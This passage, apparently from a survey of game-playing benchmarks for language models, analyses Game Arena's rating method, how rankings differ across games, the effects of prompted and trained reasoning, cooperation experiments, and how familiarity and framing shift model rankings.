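When Game Arena started, every pair of models was to play more than a hundred matches, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. Each pair now has a target, usually 40 matches, which the scheduler lowers once the results show with more than 95% confidence which model is stronger. This saved about $2.4 million of an estimated $3.8 million in model costs. When Plomecka and colleagues replayed the scheduler on an earlier chess tournament with complete results, it used 24% of the matches and found the same top five models every time.

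### From ten games to one rating

Poker has more than three times as many matches as chess, so a rating that counted all matches equally would mostly reflect the games with the most matches. For example, in the direct matches between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus won 170, Sol won 169, and 39 were draws, but 200 of these 378 matches were poker. If each of the nine games they played counts equally, Opus averages a score of 59%.

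Plomecka and colleagues balance the games as follows:

1. They reduce every match to a win (1), draw (0.5) or loss (0), whatever the margin. Bargaining results take this form too, although both players can gain from a deal.
2. If a game has N matches, each one gets a weight of 1/N, so that every game has a total weight of 1.
3. They fit one Bradley–Terry model to all the weighted results.

Let W_i be model i's weighted points, n_ij the total weight of its matches against model j, and γ_i its strength. The best fit is the set of strengths for which, for every model,

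W_i = Σ_j n_ij × γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j)

The left side is the number of points the model scored, and the right side is the number its strength predicts. The strength γ_i has no index for the game, so the leaderboard assumes that a single strength describes a model in all ten games. Plomecka and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations.

Equal weight still doesn't give each game equal influence on the gaps between models. Suppose one model leads another by 600 Elo points in one game and is level with it in a second. It should score 97% against the other model in the first game and 50% in the second. The average score of 73% corresponds to a lead of only 177 points, while the average of the two leads is 300. Part of the difference between games therefore disappears from the overall rating, even if no ranking is reversed. Across Game Arena, the average gap between two models is 235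 points in a single game but only 92 in the overall ratings.

### The top of the table

The first two rows give the overall ratings with their 95% intervals. The others give each model's rank in each game.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 424.1 | 361.1 | 356.1 | 313.3 | 283.6 |
| 95% interval | 416.2–431.6 | 354.3–368.1 | 348.6–363.5 | 306.1–320.8 | 276.5–290.1 |
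| Chess | 1 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Checkers | 1 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Four in a Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Dots and Boxes | 39 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Lines of Action | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Dark Hex | 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 | 3 |
| Poker | – | – | – | 1 | 3 |
| Bargaining | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Word Association | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Coin Game | 2 | 6 | 15 | 9 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Carbon came first in six of its nine games and second in two, but last of 39 models in Dots and Boxes. It also used the most tokens of any model in that game, about 46,000 per turn. Plomecka and colleagues don't explain this result. It could be a real weakness or a technical problem, such as replies that ran too long.

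None of the top three models has a poker rating, because the poker data end in early October, before the newest models arrived. Their overall ratings may be slightly too high as a result, since leads are small in poker and playing it tends to lower a strong model's overall rating.

The rankings have also changed quickly. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ratings when Google published *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, but by November 2026 Gemini 3 Flash was 12th.

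### How far the games agree

Rank correlations calculated from the published ratings show moderate agreement between most of these pairs of games:

| Pair of games | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Four in a Row and Lines of Action | 39 | 0.81 |
| Chess and checkers | 39 | 0.66 |
| Chess and bargaining | 39 | 0.62 |
| Chess and Dots and Boxes | 39 | 0.43 |
| Poker and bargaining | 28 | 0.39 |
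| Chess and poker | 28 | 0.34 |

A model that is strong in one game is usually above average in another, which wasn't clear from GTBench's six models. But similar games don't always produce similar rankings. The chess rankings are closer to the bargaining rankings than to those for Dots and Boxes, another board game. Gemini 4 Carbon's last place explains part of this, and excluding that model raises the correlation between chess and Dots and Boxes to 0.55.

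The overall ranking is much more stable than the rankings in single games. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other ways of combining the games, including average ranks and equal weight for each category of game. Each reversed the order of 20 to 31 of the 741 pairs of models and moved no model by more than five places. Dropping any one game left the same four models in the top four places. This shows that no single game determines the ranking, but not that a model is equally strong in every game, since an average over ten varied games can be stable even when the rankings differ from game to game.

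The size of the ratings is less certain than their order. In one simulation, Plomecka and colleagues removed each model and added it back under a schedule that ended one-sided pairings sooner. The top three models finished 61 to 71 points below their published ratings, although the published intervals are only about 15 points wide. The choice of opponents matters this much because the models don't have a single strength, so playing more close matches pulls a strong model's rating towards the middle.

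The harness, the software that passes text between the model and the game, also affects a model's rating. Plomecka and colleagues retested eight models with an updated harness, and all their ratings rose, by 21 to 101 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, from 46 to 147. New opponents joined in the same period, but the ratings of the 15 unchanged models moved by at most 27 points.

### Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

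The clearest example of results differing from game to game is the comparison between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, rated 247 and 243 in the first release. The next table compares them in each game. The expected score follows from their ratings in that game against all opponents, and the last column shows which model wrote more reasoning per turn.

| Game | Opus rating | Sol rating | Expected score for Opus | Direct matches (Opus wins–draws–Sol wins) | More reasoning tokens |
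|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1162 | 878 | 84% | 4–0–0 | Opus, 2.9 times |
| Four in a Row | 678 | 345 | 87% | 8–0–2 | Opus, 2.1 times |
| Dots and Boxes | 579 | 436 | 69% | 28–0–8 | Opus, 2.8 times |
| Lines of Action | 822 | 522 | 85% | 14–1–3 | Opus, 1.7 times |
| Dark Hex | 315 | 316 | 50% | 25–0–15 | Opus, 3.0 times |
| Coin Game | 406 | 416 | 49% | 7–26–7 | Opus, 3.0 times |
| Chess | 693 | 1134 | 7% | 0–0–8 | Opus, 1.1 times |
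| Poker | 375 | 417 | 44% | 82–0–118 | Sol, 2.2 times |
| Bargaining | 152 | 218 | 41% | 2–12–8 | Sol, 2.1 times |

Opus's expected score ranges from 7% in chess to 87% in Four in a Row, whereas the overall ratings from the first release imply a score of about 51% in each of these games.

Some of the direct results come from very few matches, but the ratings also draw on matches against many other opponents. In bargaining, Sol's 8–2 lead over Opus could be luck (p ≈ 0.11), but its rating interval of 208–226 is far above Opus's 141–164, so the difference is real. In poker, the direct result alone is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01). In Dark Hex, Opus beat Sol 25–15, but that margin could easily be chance, and the two models did equally well against the whole field.

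Opus and Sol also played poker in different styles. Over 2,000 hands, Opus bet or raised in 50% of its actions, while Sol did so in 29% and more often checked or called.

Each model usually reasoned more in the games where it did better, but chess, Dark Hex and the Coin Game were exceptions. In the Coin Game, Opus wrote three times as much as Sol but only tied, and in chess it wrote slightly more but lost every match.

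In the November table, which adds 16 new models, Opus leads Sol by 248 points to 222, and their intervals no longer overlap. Neither model had changed, but the overall rating depends on the pool of opponents and on which games a model has played. Opus no longer has a rating in Word Association, where Sol had beaten it 3–1.

### Skill profiles

To describe such differences, Plomecka and colleagues had 15 game researchers and enthusiasts rate how much each game demands six kinds of skill, from 0 to 5. These are the averages for five of the games:

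| Game | Planning | Tactics | Spatial reasoning | Hidden information | Reasoning about others | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4.9 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Lines of Action | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Poker | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Bargaining | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Word Association | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 |

Each skill score in a model's profile is the model's average advantage in a game multiplied by the game's demand for that skill, averaged over the games. The scores are then rescaled so that the weakest of the 39 models gets 0 and the strongest gets 1.

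Opus scores higher than Sol on planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, and lower on the other three skills. These scores fairly summarize most of their results, but they don't show that the skills caused them. Chess has the highest planning score of the ten games, yet Opus ranks only 26th in it. The board games score high on planning, tactics and spatial reasoning together, so the calculation can't separate the three. Opus's language score comes almost entirely from poker and bargaining, which require little language.

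The profiles also don't predict well which games will rank models similarly. Poker and bargaining have similar profiles in the table, yet among the 28 models with poker ratings, the bargaining ranking agrees slightly better with chess (0.50) than with poker (0.39). Some profiles also rely on few raters. Only three people rated Lines of Action and the Coin Game, and the four who rated Dark Hex often disagreed.

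### Whether one score is meaningful

The results of the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Much of the change in MindGames rankings from game to game comes from the mix of agents that entered and the small samples. The agents included small models tuned for particular games, and one of these failed almost completely at the format of a single game. The five small agents also played only 44 to 69 Codenames matches each, which is too few to rank them. The models in Game Arena played between 3,739 and 10,774 matches each across its games, so chance affects their rankings much less.

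Rankings agree more closely from game to game in Game Arena than in MindGames, but large reversals remain. Sol, for example, leads Opus in chess but trails it in checkers. Such reversals suggest that errors and small samples are not the whole explanation, and they support the doubt that a single ability determines results in every game. Game Arena's overall rating is still useful as an average over ten particular games, but the ratings for individual games, which Plomecka and colleagues also publish, are better for predicting a match in one game.

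It is less clear how much of the remaining difference is strategic. The MindGames organisers recommend reporting error-free games separately, along with how often each agent and its opponents forfeit. Plomecka and colleagues don't separate matches lost through invalid moves from the rest. A new harness alone may have raised some models by dozens of points, so some of the apparent unevenness in strategic skill in Game Arena may also be uneven success at following the rules and format.

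## When more reasoning improves play: prompted and trained reasoning compared

Studies of language models in games use "chain of thought" for three different things:

- A *plain instruction* asks the model to think before it moves, as in GTBench. It gives the model room to write but no help with what to write.
- A *guided prompt* also lists what to think about, such as each opponent's next bid in K-Level Reasoning or the immediate wins in GAMEBoT.
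- *Trained reasoning* comes from reinforcement learning. The model practises on many problems, and training strengthens the reasoning that leads to good results.

In the Nim mistake in GTBench, the model had the right winning rule but got the sum wrong, and its plain instructions didn't include a step for checking. A guided prompt could have included one, and a model trained to reason may check its work without being told to. The mistake is therefore poor evidence against guided prompts, trained reasoning, or reasoning in general.

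Positive results are just as hard to generalize. A guided prompt may help because it contains strategy advice, not because it makes the model reason more. A reasoning model may play better because it is newer or had better training data. The cleanest test compares the same model with reasoning on and off, although with reasoning off, the model keeps whatever else it learned in training.

### Estimating depth from choices

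*LLM Strategic Reasoning* compares 22 models without checking whether they found an equilibrium or won. Each model played 13 small games 30 times each, and the researchers estimated how many steps of "what will they do?" best explained its choices. The method is a statistical version of level-k thinking:

1. A player's level k comes from a Poisson distribution with mean τ, so level k has probability τᵏe^(−τ)/k!. Level 0 picks at random.
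2. A level-k player assumes that the others are at lower levels and works out the expected payoff U of each action.
3. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(γkU). A higher γ means that it picks the better action more reliably.
4. The researchers find the τ and γ that make the observed choices most likely, and report τ as the model's reasoning depth.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting (testifying) leaves a player better off whatever the other player does, so players at every level above 0 should defect. If γ is high, the predicted share of defection at depth τ is 1 − e^(−τ)/2. DeepSeek-R1's depth of 2.72 corresponds to defecting 97% of the time, and o1's depth of 0.14 corresponds to 57%. "Depth" in this game therefore measures only how often a model defects, and a model that reasoned carefully and decided to cooperate would get a low score.

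The printed cooperative game has a similar problem. Two players who both take a risk earn 8 each, but a player who takes it alone earns 0. The safe option earns 7 or 5, depending on the other player's choice. Against a random player, the risk averages 4 and the safe option 6, so every level above 0 plays safe. With a high γ, great reasoning depth in this game means avoiding the outcome that is best for both players. Where γ is close to zero, as it is for GLM-4 in 12 of the 13 games, every level chooses almost at random, so the data barely constrain τ.

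With those caveats, reasoning models led. The model o3-mini had the greatest depth, alone or tied, in seven games, o1 in six and DeepSeek-R1 in five. But in the basic competitive game, o1 came first and DeepSeek-R1 came last. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a Granite model with 3 billion parameters came first and o1 came last.

The researchers looked for an explanation in the models' written reasoning. They found that o1 mostly used *maximin*, choosing the option with the best worst case, while o3-mini usually predicted the opponent's move and responded to it, falling back on maximin when unsure. DeepSeek-R1 assumed that opponents would pursue their own payoffs and gave little thought to hostile play.

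The paper suggests that maximin made o1 too cautious in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. But in the version printed in the paper, the worst-case payoff is 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Maximin therefore recommends defecting, which would have given o1 a high score, so something else must explain its result.

They also counted the tokens that the three leading models wrote:

| Game | o1: tokens, depth | o3-mini: tokens, depth | DeepSeek-R1: tokens, depth |
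|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 7,747, 4.74 | 8,938, 1.31 | 10,980, 0.08 |
| Cooperative | 3,198, 2.80 | 5,967, 3.55 | 1,765, 3.55 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3,473, 0.14 | 5,944, 3.35 | 2,318, 2.72 |

The model with the shortest reasoning showed the greatest depth in the competitive game, while the model with the longest did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers interpret long reasoning as a sign of hesitation, since DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in the competitive game often contained repeated self-doubt. That is plausible, but the table compares three different models, so it can't show how reasoning at greater or shorter length would change one model's results in the same game.

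Simply instructing models to reason made no consistent difference. Among the 11 models in this test that weren't already trained to reason, the instruction raised 68 of the depth estimates and lowered 73. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a base model, so they allow a rough comparison between prompting and training. The instruction raised V3's depth in 7 of 12 games, while R1 had greater depth than V3 in 10 of 13.

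### Training a model to predict its opponent

Ordinary reinforcement learning in games rewards the result, so a model can win after reasoning badly and have the bad reasoning reinforced. He, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Strat-Reasoner*, reward part of the reasoning directly. Two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, play each other, one in each seat. On every turn, a player thinks freely and then fills in four short statements:

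1. What the opponent was trying to do with its last move.
2. What move the opponent expects from the player now.
3. The player's own aim.
4. What the opponent will do next.

The training program has access to both players' reasoning, so it can check these guesses. It compares the first with the opponent's written aim, the second with the opponent's written prediction, and the last with the opponent's next move. The untrained base model scores how well each guess matches, from 0 to 1. In one Tic-Tac-Toe example, the player guessed that the opponent wanted to prevent a diagonal, and the opponent had written that it was blocking one. The guess scored 0.90, and five other models gave it between 0.85 and 1.00.

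The average of the three grades is the turn's reasoning score S. To judge whether a score is good for that position, the model writes two alternative replies, and each gets

A_reasoning = (S − mean of the two scores) / (their standard deviation)

With only two replies, this formula gives the better one the same bonus whether it won by 0.01 or by 0.5. Training therefore learns which reply predicted the opponent better, but not by how much. The full training signal is

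A = A_game + 0.2 × A_reasoning

where A_game is the reward from the rest of the game minus the average for the batch.

He et al. tested the reasoning reward in MiniHanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards. Without the reward, a model given the same guided prompt and trained on the same game did no better than the baseline. But raising the reward's weight from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered the final return from 2.37 to 1.81 out of a possible 4, presumably because the model then focused too much on guessing its partner's thoughts and too little on playing the right cards.

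### What the 22.1% gain measures

The headline result is an average improvement of 22.1%. The paper doesn't define this figure, but averaging the percentage gains over Qwen3-4B across all 14 published scores gives the same number. Each score in the table is an average over the seats and opponents tested.

| Game | Trained on this game | Number of scores | Qwen3-4B | Strat-Reasoner | Average relative gain |
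|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | Yes | 4 | 67.6 | 80.8 | 20% |
| Kuhn poker | Yes | 2 | 70.4 | 92.3 | 31% |
| MiniHanabi | Yes | 1 | 58.5 | 80.2 | 37% |
| Connect Four | No | 4 | 60.3 | 71.5 | 19% |
| Leduc hold'em (a small poker game) | No | 2 | 58.8 | 68.4 | 16% |
| SimpleHanabi | No | 1 | 55.5 | 68.6 | 24% |

The gain is relative. In absolute terms, it averages 13.9 points on the 100-point scale. Eight of the 14 scores come from Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four, so these two games count for more in the average than the other four combined.

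He and colleagues don't give the formula for their scoring scale. In Kuhn poker, the opponent plays an exact Nash equilibrium, against which the first player loses at least 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. If 0 meant losing two chips every hand and 100 meant winning two, nobody could score much above 49 in that seat. Strat-Reasoner scored 94, so the scale must work differently. A relative gain depends on where the scale's zero is, so the 31% gain can't be converted into chips or wins.

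Strat-Reasoner trained a separate version of its model for each seat in each of the three training games, then tested each version on a harder, related game. The gains in the new games are good evidence that some of the skill transfers from Tic-Tac-Toe to Connect Four, but they don't show transfer from poker to board games. GPT-5-mini remained far ahead in Connect Four, scoring 98 or above against the weaker search program, compared with 70 for Strat-Reasoner.

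Much of the gain is possible without scoring the reasoning. MARSHAL, an earlier method that trains a model of the same size through self-play and rewards game results, averages 9.3 points above Qwen3-4B on the same 14 scores. Strat-Reasoner averages 4.6 points above MARSHAL.

### When reasoning lowers the group's total

In Li and Shirado's version of the public goods game, four players each have 100 points to keep or contribute. A player who keeps the points while the other three contribute ends with 250, but each player ends with 200 if everyone contributes and 100 if nobody does.

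GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 one-shot games when it answered directly, but in only 33 when it first wrote 15 steps of reasoning. The model drew up these steps itself, and one list ended with a step to "ensure self-interest", although the prompt set no such goal. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer also reduced cooperation, by 58%.

The researchers then compared four pairs of models, with 100 trials per game:

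| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma, times cooperated | Public goods, times contributed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Only the Claude row compares the same model with reasoning on and off, and its drop is small. The much larger drops in the first two rows may come partly from other differences in training. In repeated play, the models also influenced each other. In groups of two GPT-4o and two o1 models, GPT-4o contributed less over time and o1 contributed more, but the group's overall contribution rate still fell from about 58% to below 50%.

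In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let players enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round every copy chose to join either a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that didn't. Each player earns 52 tokens in a round if everyone contributes all 20 of their tokens, and 40 if nobody contributes.

| Model | Average contribution | Average earnings per round |
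|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |

The paper's main finding is that all the reasoning models contributed less than the others. But o3-mini contributed more and earned less at higher reasoning effort. Punishment probably explains the lower earnings. Each token spent on punishment takes three from the target, so the group loses four, while rewards only move tokens between players. At high effort, contributions alone would have given each player about 47.5 tokens per round, so punishments must have destroyed more than ten. At low effort, they destroyed about two. The high-effort result and o1-preview's result each come from a single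 run, so the trend needs more data.

Studies from 2026 don't support a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including two with thinking both on and off. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time in one mode and 39.8% in the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. Differences between models were far larger. Against the same opponents, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%.

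*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that newer reasoning models cooperated about as often in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as older models without reasoning (52–57% compared with 43–57%). The newer models cooperated selectively, 91% of the time with a generous partner and 18% with one that exploited them. In the last round with a generous partner, when neither player could retaliate any more, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected.

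The same researchers used a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, sometimes defecting to match a hostile partner, while the newer ones always cooperated. So reasoning may help a model tell when cooperation is the better choice. But even with reduced thinking budgets, the newer models beat the older ones, which suggests that at least part of the improvement comes from training rather than from extra thinking on each turn.

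Reasoning doesn't always lead models to the selfish optimum either. In the tasks of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents lose nothing by helping others and gain nothing by withholding help, yet o3's private reasoning contained 373 uses of terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position". Removing written reasoning can make behaviour erratic. In one dilemma from *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-4-Scout without reasoning cooperated 99% of the time with a history of three rounds and never with a history of five.

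### Does reasoning help mainly with calculation?

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) combined published comparisons with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. It found that written reasoning helped a lot in mathematics and logic, and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, reasoning made almost no difference unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign. The review covers prompted reasoning, so its findings are out of date for today's reasoning models.

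Some game results fit this view well. Plain instructions helped a lot in TMGBench and the guessing game, where a good answer requires only a short calculation.

Tic-Tac-Toe and Nim are symbolic too, yet the same kind of instruction left GTBench's averages almost unchanged, probably because these games require a correct calculation on nearly every turn, often covering several possible replies. The review also found that written reasoning does worse than a dedicated symbolic solver, which is consistent with the models' losses to search programs.

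GameBench fits the review's findings less well, because GPT-3.5 gained most in Are You the Traitor?, which consists of conversation. However, its scores rest on few matches. The cooperation experiments are hard to compare with the review for a different reason, which is that the review used questions with correct answers. GPT-4o may correctly calculate that keeping its points leaves it with more, and still end up worse off if the other players do the same.

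Written reasoning helps most reliably when a good move follows from a short calculation that the model can do correctly. Training seems to let a model do longer calculations. In TMGBench, o3-mini reached 93% whether or not the prompt asked for reasoning.

The table collects results from the different suites. Each row uses its study's own measure, so effect sizes can't be compared between rows.

| Suite or study | Models | Type of reasoning | Effect by game |
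|---|---|---|---|
| GTBench | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama and CodeLlama models | Plain instruction | Ten-game average: from +0.03 (Llama-3) to −0.13 (Llama-2) |
| *K-Level Reasoning* | GPT-4 | Plain instruction | Guessing game: 16% → 42% of rounds; auction: 6.5 → 7.4 days; negotiation: 39% → 54% of games |
| *K-Level Reasoning* | GPT-4 | Guided prompt, compared with direct | Guessing game: 16% → 65%; auction: 6.5 → 9.0 days; negotiation: 39% → 59% |
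| GameBench | GPT-4 | Plain instruction | Better in eight games, worse in Santorini |
| GAMEBoT | Five models | Guided prompt, compared with plain instruction | Tic-Tac-Toe: 54 wins to 24; Connect Four: 58 to 42 |
| γ-Bench | GPT-3.5 | Plain instruction | Diner's Dilemma: 4 → 82.5, but lower earnings; other seven games: +2.5 on average |
| TMGBench | GPT-4o | Plain instruction | Equilibria: 52% → 80% correct |
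| *LLM Strategic Reasoning* | 11 models | Plain instruction | Depth: up in 68 cases, down in 73 |
| *LLM Strategic Reasoning* | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Trained | Depth: R1 higher in 10 of 13 games |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Further training with a guided prompt | Gains from 16% (Leduc hold'em) to 37% (MiniHanabi) |
| Li and Shirado | GPT-4o | Prompted, 15 steps | Public goods: 96% → 33% contributed |
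| Li and Shirado | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Trained, off → on | Public goods: 99% → 93%; Prisoner's Dilemma: 100% → 96% |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | o3-mini | Trained, low → high effort | Public goods: contributions 9.3 → 12.6, earnings 43.7 → 37.0 |
| Affonso | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Trained, off and on | Cooperation games: differences of 0.5 and 2 percentage points |
| de Melo and colleagues | Three older and three newer models | Trained, with other changes | Harmony game: about 60% → 100% cooperation; Prisoner's Dilemma: similar overall |

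## Why the same models rank differently in different games

More reasoning helps in some games and not in others, which can move one model up the rankings and another down. Rankings could also change if models know some games better than others, react to the story around a game, have trouble with the format of the moves or pursue different aims. Some differences may also come from how researchers measure play.

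A factor can change how models rank only if it affects some of them more than others, so the most useful tests vary one factor across several models and keep the rules and payoffs the same.

### Familiarity

If models rely on remembered strategy, they should play worse when researchers disguise a familiar game, with the largest drop in the models that rely on it most. GTBench can't test this, because Duan and colleagues name Tic-Tac-Toe in the prompt and explain its usual rules.

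Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, compared ordinary Tic-Tac-Toe with four disguises:

- *Hidden* replaces X and O with B and W and leaves out the name of the game.
- *Magic square* replaces the board with the numbers 1 to 9. Players take numbers in turn, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins.
- *Magic square + 5* adds 5 to every number, so the target becomes 30.
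- *Story* turns the magic square into a race across a river 15 units wide, which a player has to cross in exactly three jumps.

All five versions are the same game. The numbers 1 to 9 fit into a grid with the rows 2–7–6, 9–5–1 and 4–3–8, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three of these numbers do. Nine models played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. The table gives the percentage of their moves that were optimal, leaving out positions where every move was equally good.

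| Model | Ordinary | Hidden | Magic square | Magic square + 5 | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 98.2 | 100 | 93.7 | 95.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 70.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 94.9 | 95.6 | 100 | 98.6 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 92.3 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 95.3 |
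| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 77.9 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 87.1 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 84.4 |

Most models handled most of the disguised versions of Tic-Tac-Toe well. Seven of the nine played the magic square version better than the ordinary game, perhaps because the magic square is a well-known puzzle. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fell from fifth place in the ordinary game to last in the story version. The rank correlation between those two versions is 0.71, not much higher than the 0.66 between chess and checkers in Game Arena. The comparison is rough, because there are only nine models and some are nearly tied, but it suggests that describing a game differently can change a ranking about as much as switching to another game.

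Lost familiarity is only one possible reason for the drop. The name Tic-Tac-Toe appeared in Flash Lite's reasoning in only 26% of cases in the "+ 5" version, where the model played almost perfectly, and in 19% in the story, where it did not. The story also takes more work to translate into a board position. Flash Lite generated about 2,200 tokens per move in the ordinary game and 8,800 in the story.

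Models can also play a familiar game badly. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 played ordinary Nim perfectly or almost perfectly, but lost all 30 Connect Four games against MCTS. Connect Four is just as well known, but it has no short formula like the one for Nim.

Newly written rules make it much harder for models to rely on memorised advice. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, had o1 write 1,000 two-player games. The 126 that passed their checks make up gg-bench. Each model played 30 matches of every game against a program that had learned by playing itself. GPT-4o won 9% of its matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 10%, compared with 31% for o3-mini, 33% for DeepSeek-R1 and 36% for o1.

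So memorised strategy can't fully explain why reasoning models play better. But gg-bench has no matching set of familiar games, so it doesn't show how much unfamiliar rules lower each model's performance. A game with new rules can also be equivalent to an old one. In one example, players claim squares on a line of 13, never next to an occupied square, and a player who can't move loses. This game has the same structure as Dawson's Chess, which mathematicians have studied for decades.

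Studies that changed the payoffs got conflicting results. Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the incentives unchanged, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that it shifted cooperation by up to 64 percentage points, in opposite directions for different models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma hardly changed when each player got 3 or 7 extra points whenever the other cooperated. Scaling had the largest effect when payoffs were small, which may explain part of the disagreement.

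### Framing

The story around a game can affect a model's choices even when the prompt states the payoffs. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) combined four games with five stories, including a meeting between two chief executives and a chat between two friends. Each model made 300 choices in each combination.

All four games use the payoffs 10, 5, 3 and 2, but assign them to different combinations of choices. In the Prisoner's Delight, also called the harmony game, cooperating is always the better choice. In Snowdrift, a player does best by doing the opposite of the other player, and in the Stag Hunt, by doing the same.

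In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) read the cooperation rates for two of the stories off the published charts. The arrows below go from the business story to the friends story.

| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperate alone | Defect alone | Both defect | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 9% → 32% | 3% → 91% | 0% → 99% |
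| Snowdrift | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 13% → 34% | 14% → 93% | 0% → 99% |
| Stag Hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 17% → 34% | 57% → 100% | 82% → 100% |
| Prisoner's Delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 19% → 43% | 86% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, changing the story exactly reverses the order of the models. GPT-3.5 cooperates most in the business story and least in the friends story, while GPT-4 does the opposite.

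Lorè and Heydari concluded that the story matters more than the game for GPT-3.5, and that the reverse is true for GPT-4. That holds for GPT-4 on average over the five stories, but the friends story overrode the payoffs almost completely. It may have changed GPT-4's aim as well as the wording, and a player who values the friendship more than the points is playing a different game. In an explanation printed in Lorè and Heydari's preprint, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 gave maintaining the friendship as an objective that both players shared.

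Newer models are still sensitive to framing. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models stories about high-stakes AI risks, such as two countries deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Both players cooperated in 47% of cases when the Prisoner's Dilemma was presented only as a story, but models chose the equilibrium action, defection, 91% of the time when they were given only the payoffs.

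In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken (another name for Snowdrift), adding the payoff numbers to the stories lowered the share of outcomes with the highest combined payoff by 10.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family and Gemini 3 Flash, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o hardly changed. A benchmark that gives the payoffs as numbers can therefore rank these models differently from one that only describes the payoffs in words.

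An even smaller change of wording had a large effect in a voting task. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to choose A, which was always safe, or B, which was fatal unless enough others chose it too. One wording started with the individual's survival, and the other described what would happen to the group. The share choosing B was 4.3% with the individual wording and 68.8% with the group wording. Of the 11 model families, DeepSeek's was the most likely to choose B with the individual wording (25%) and the least likely with the group wording (35%).

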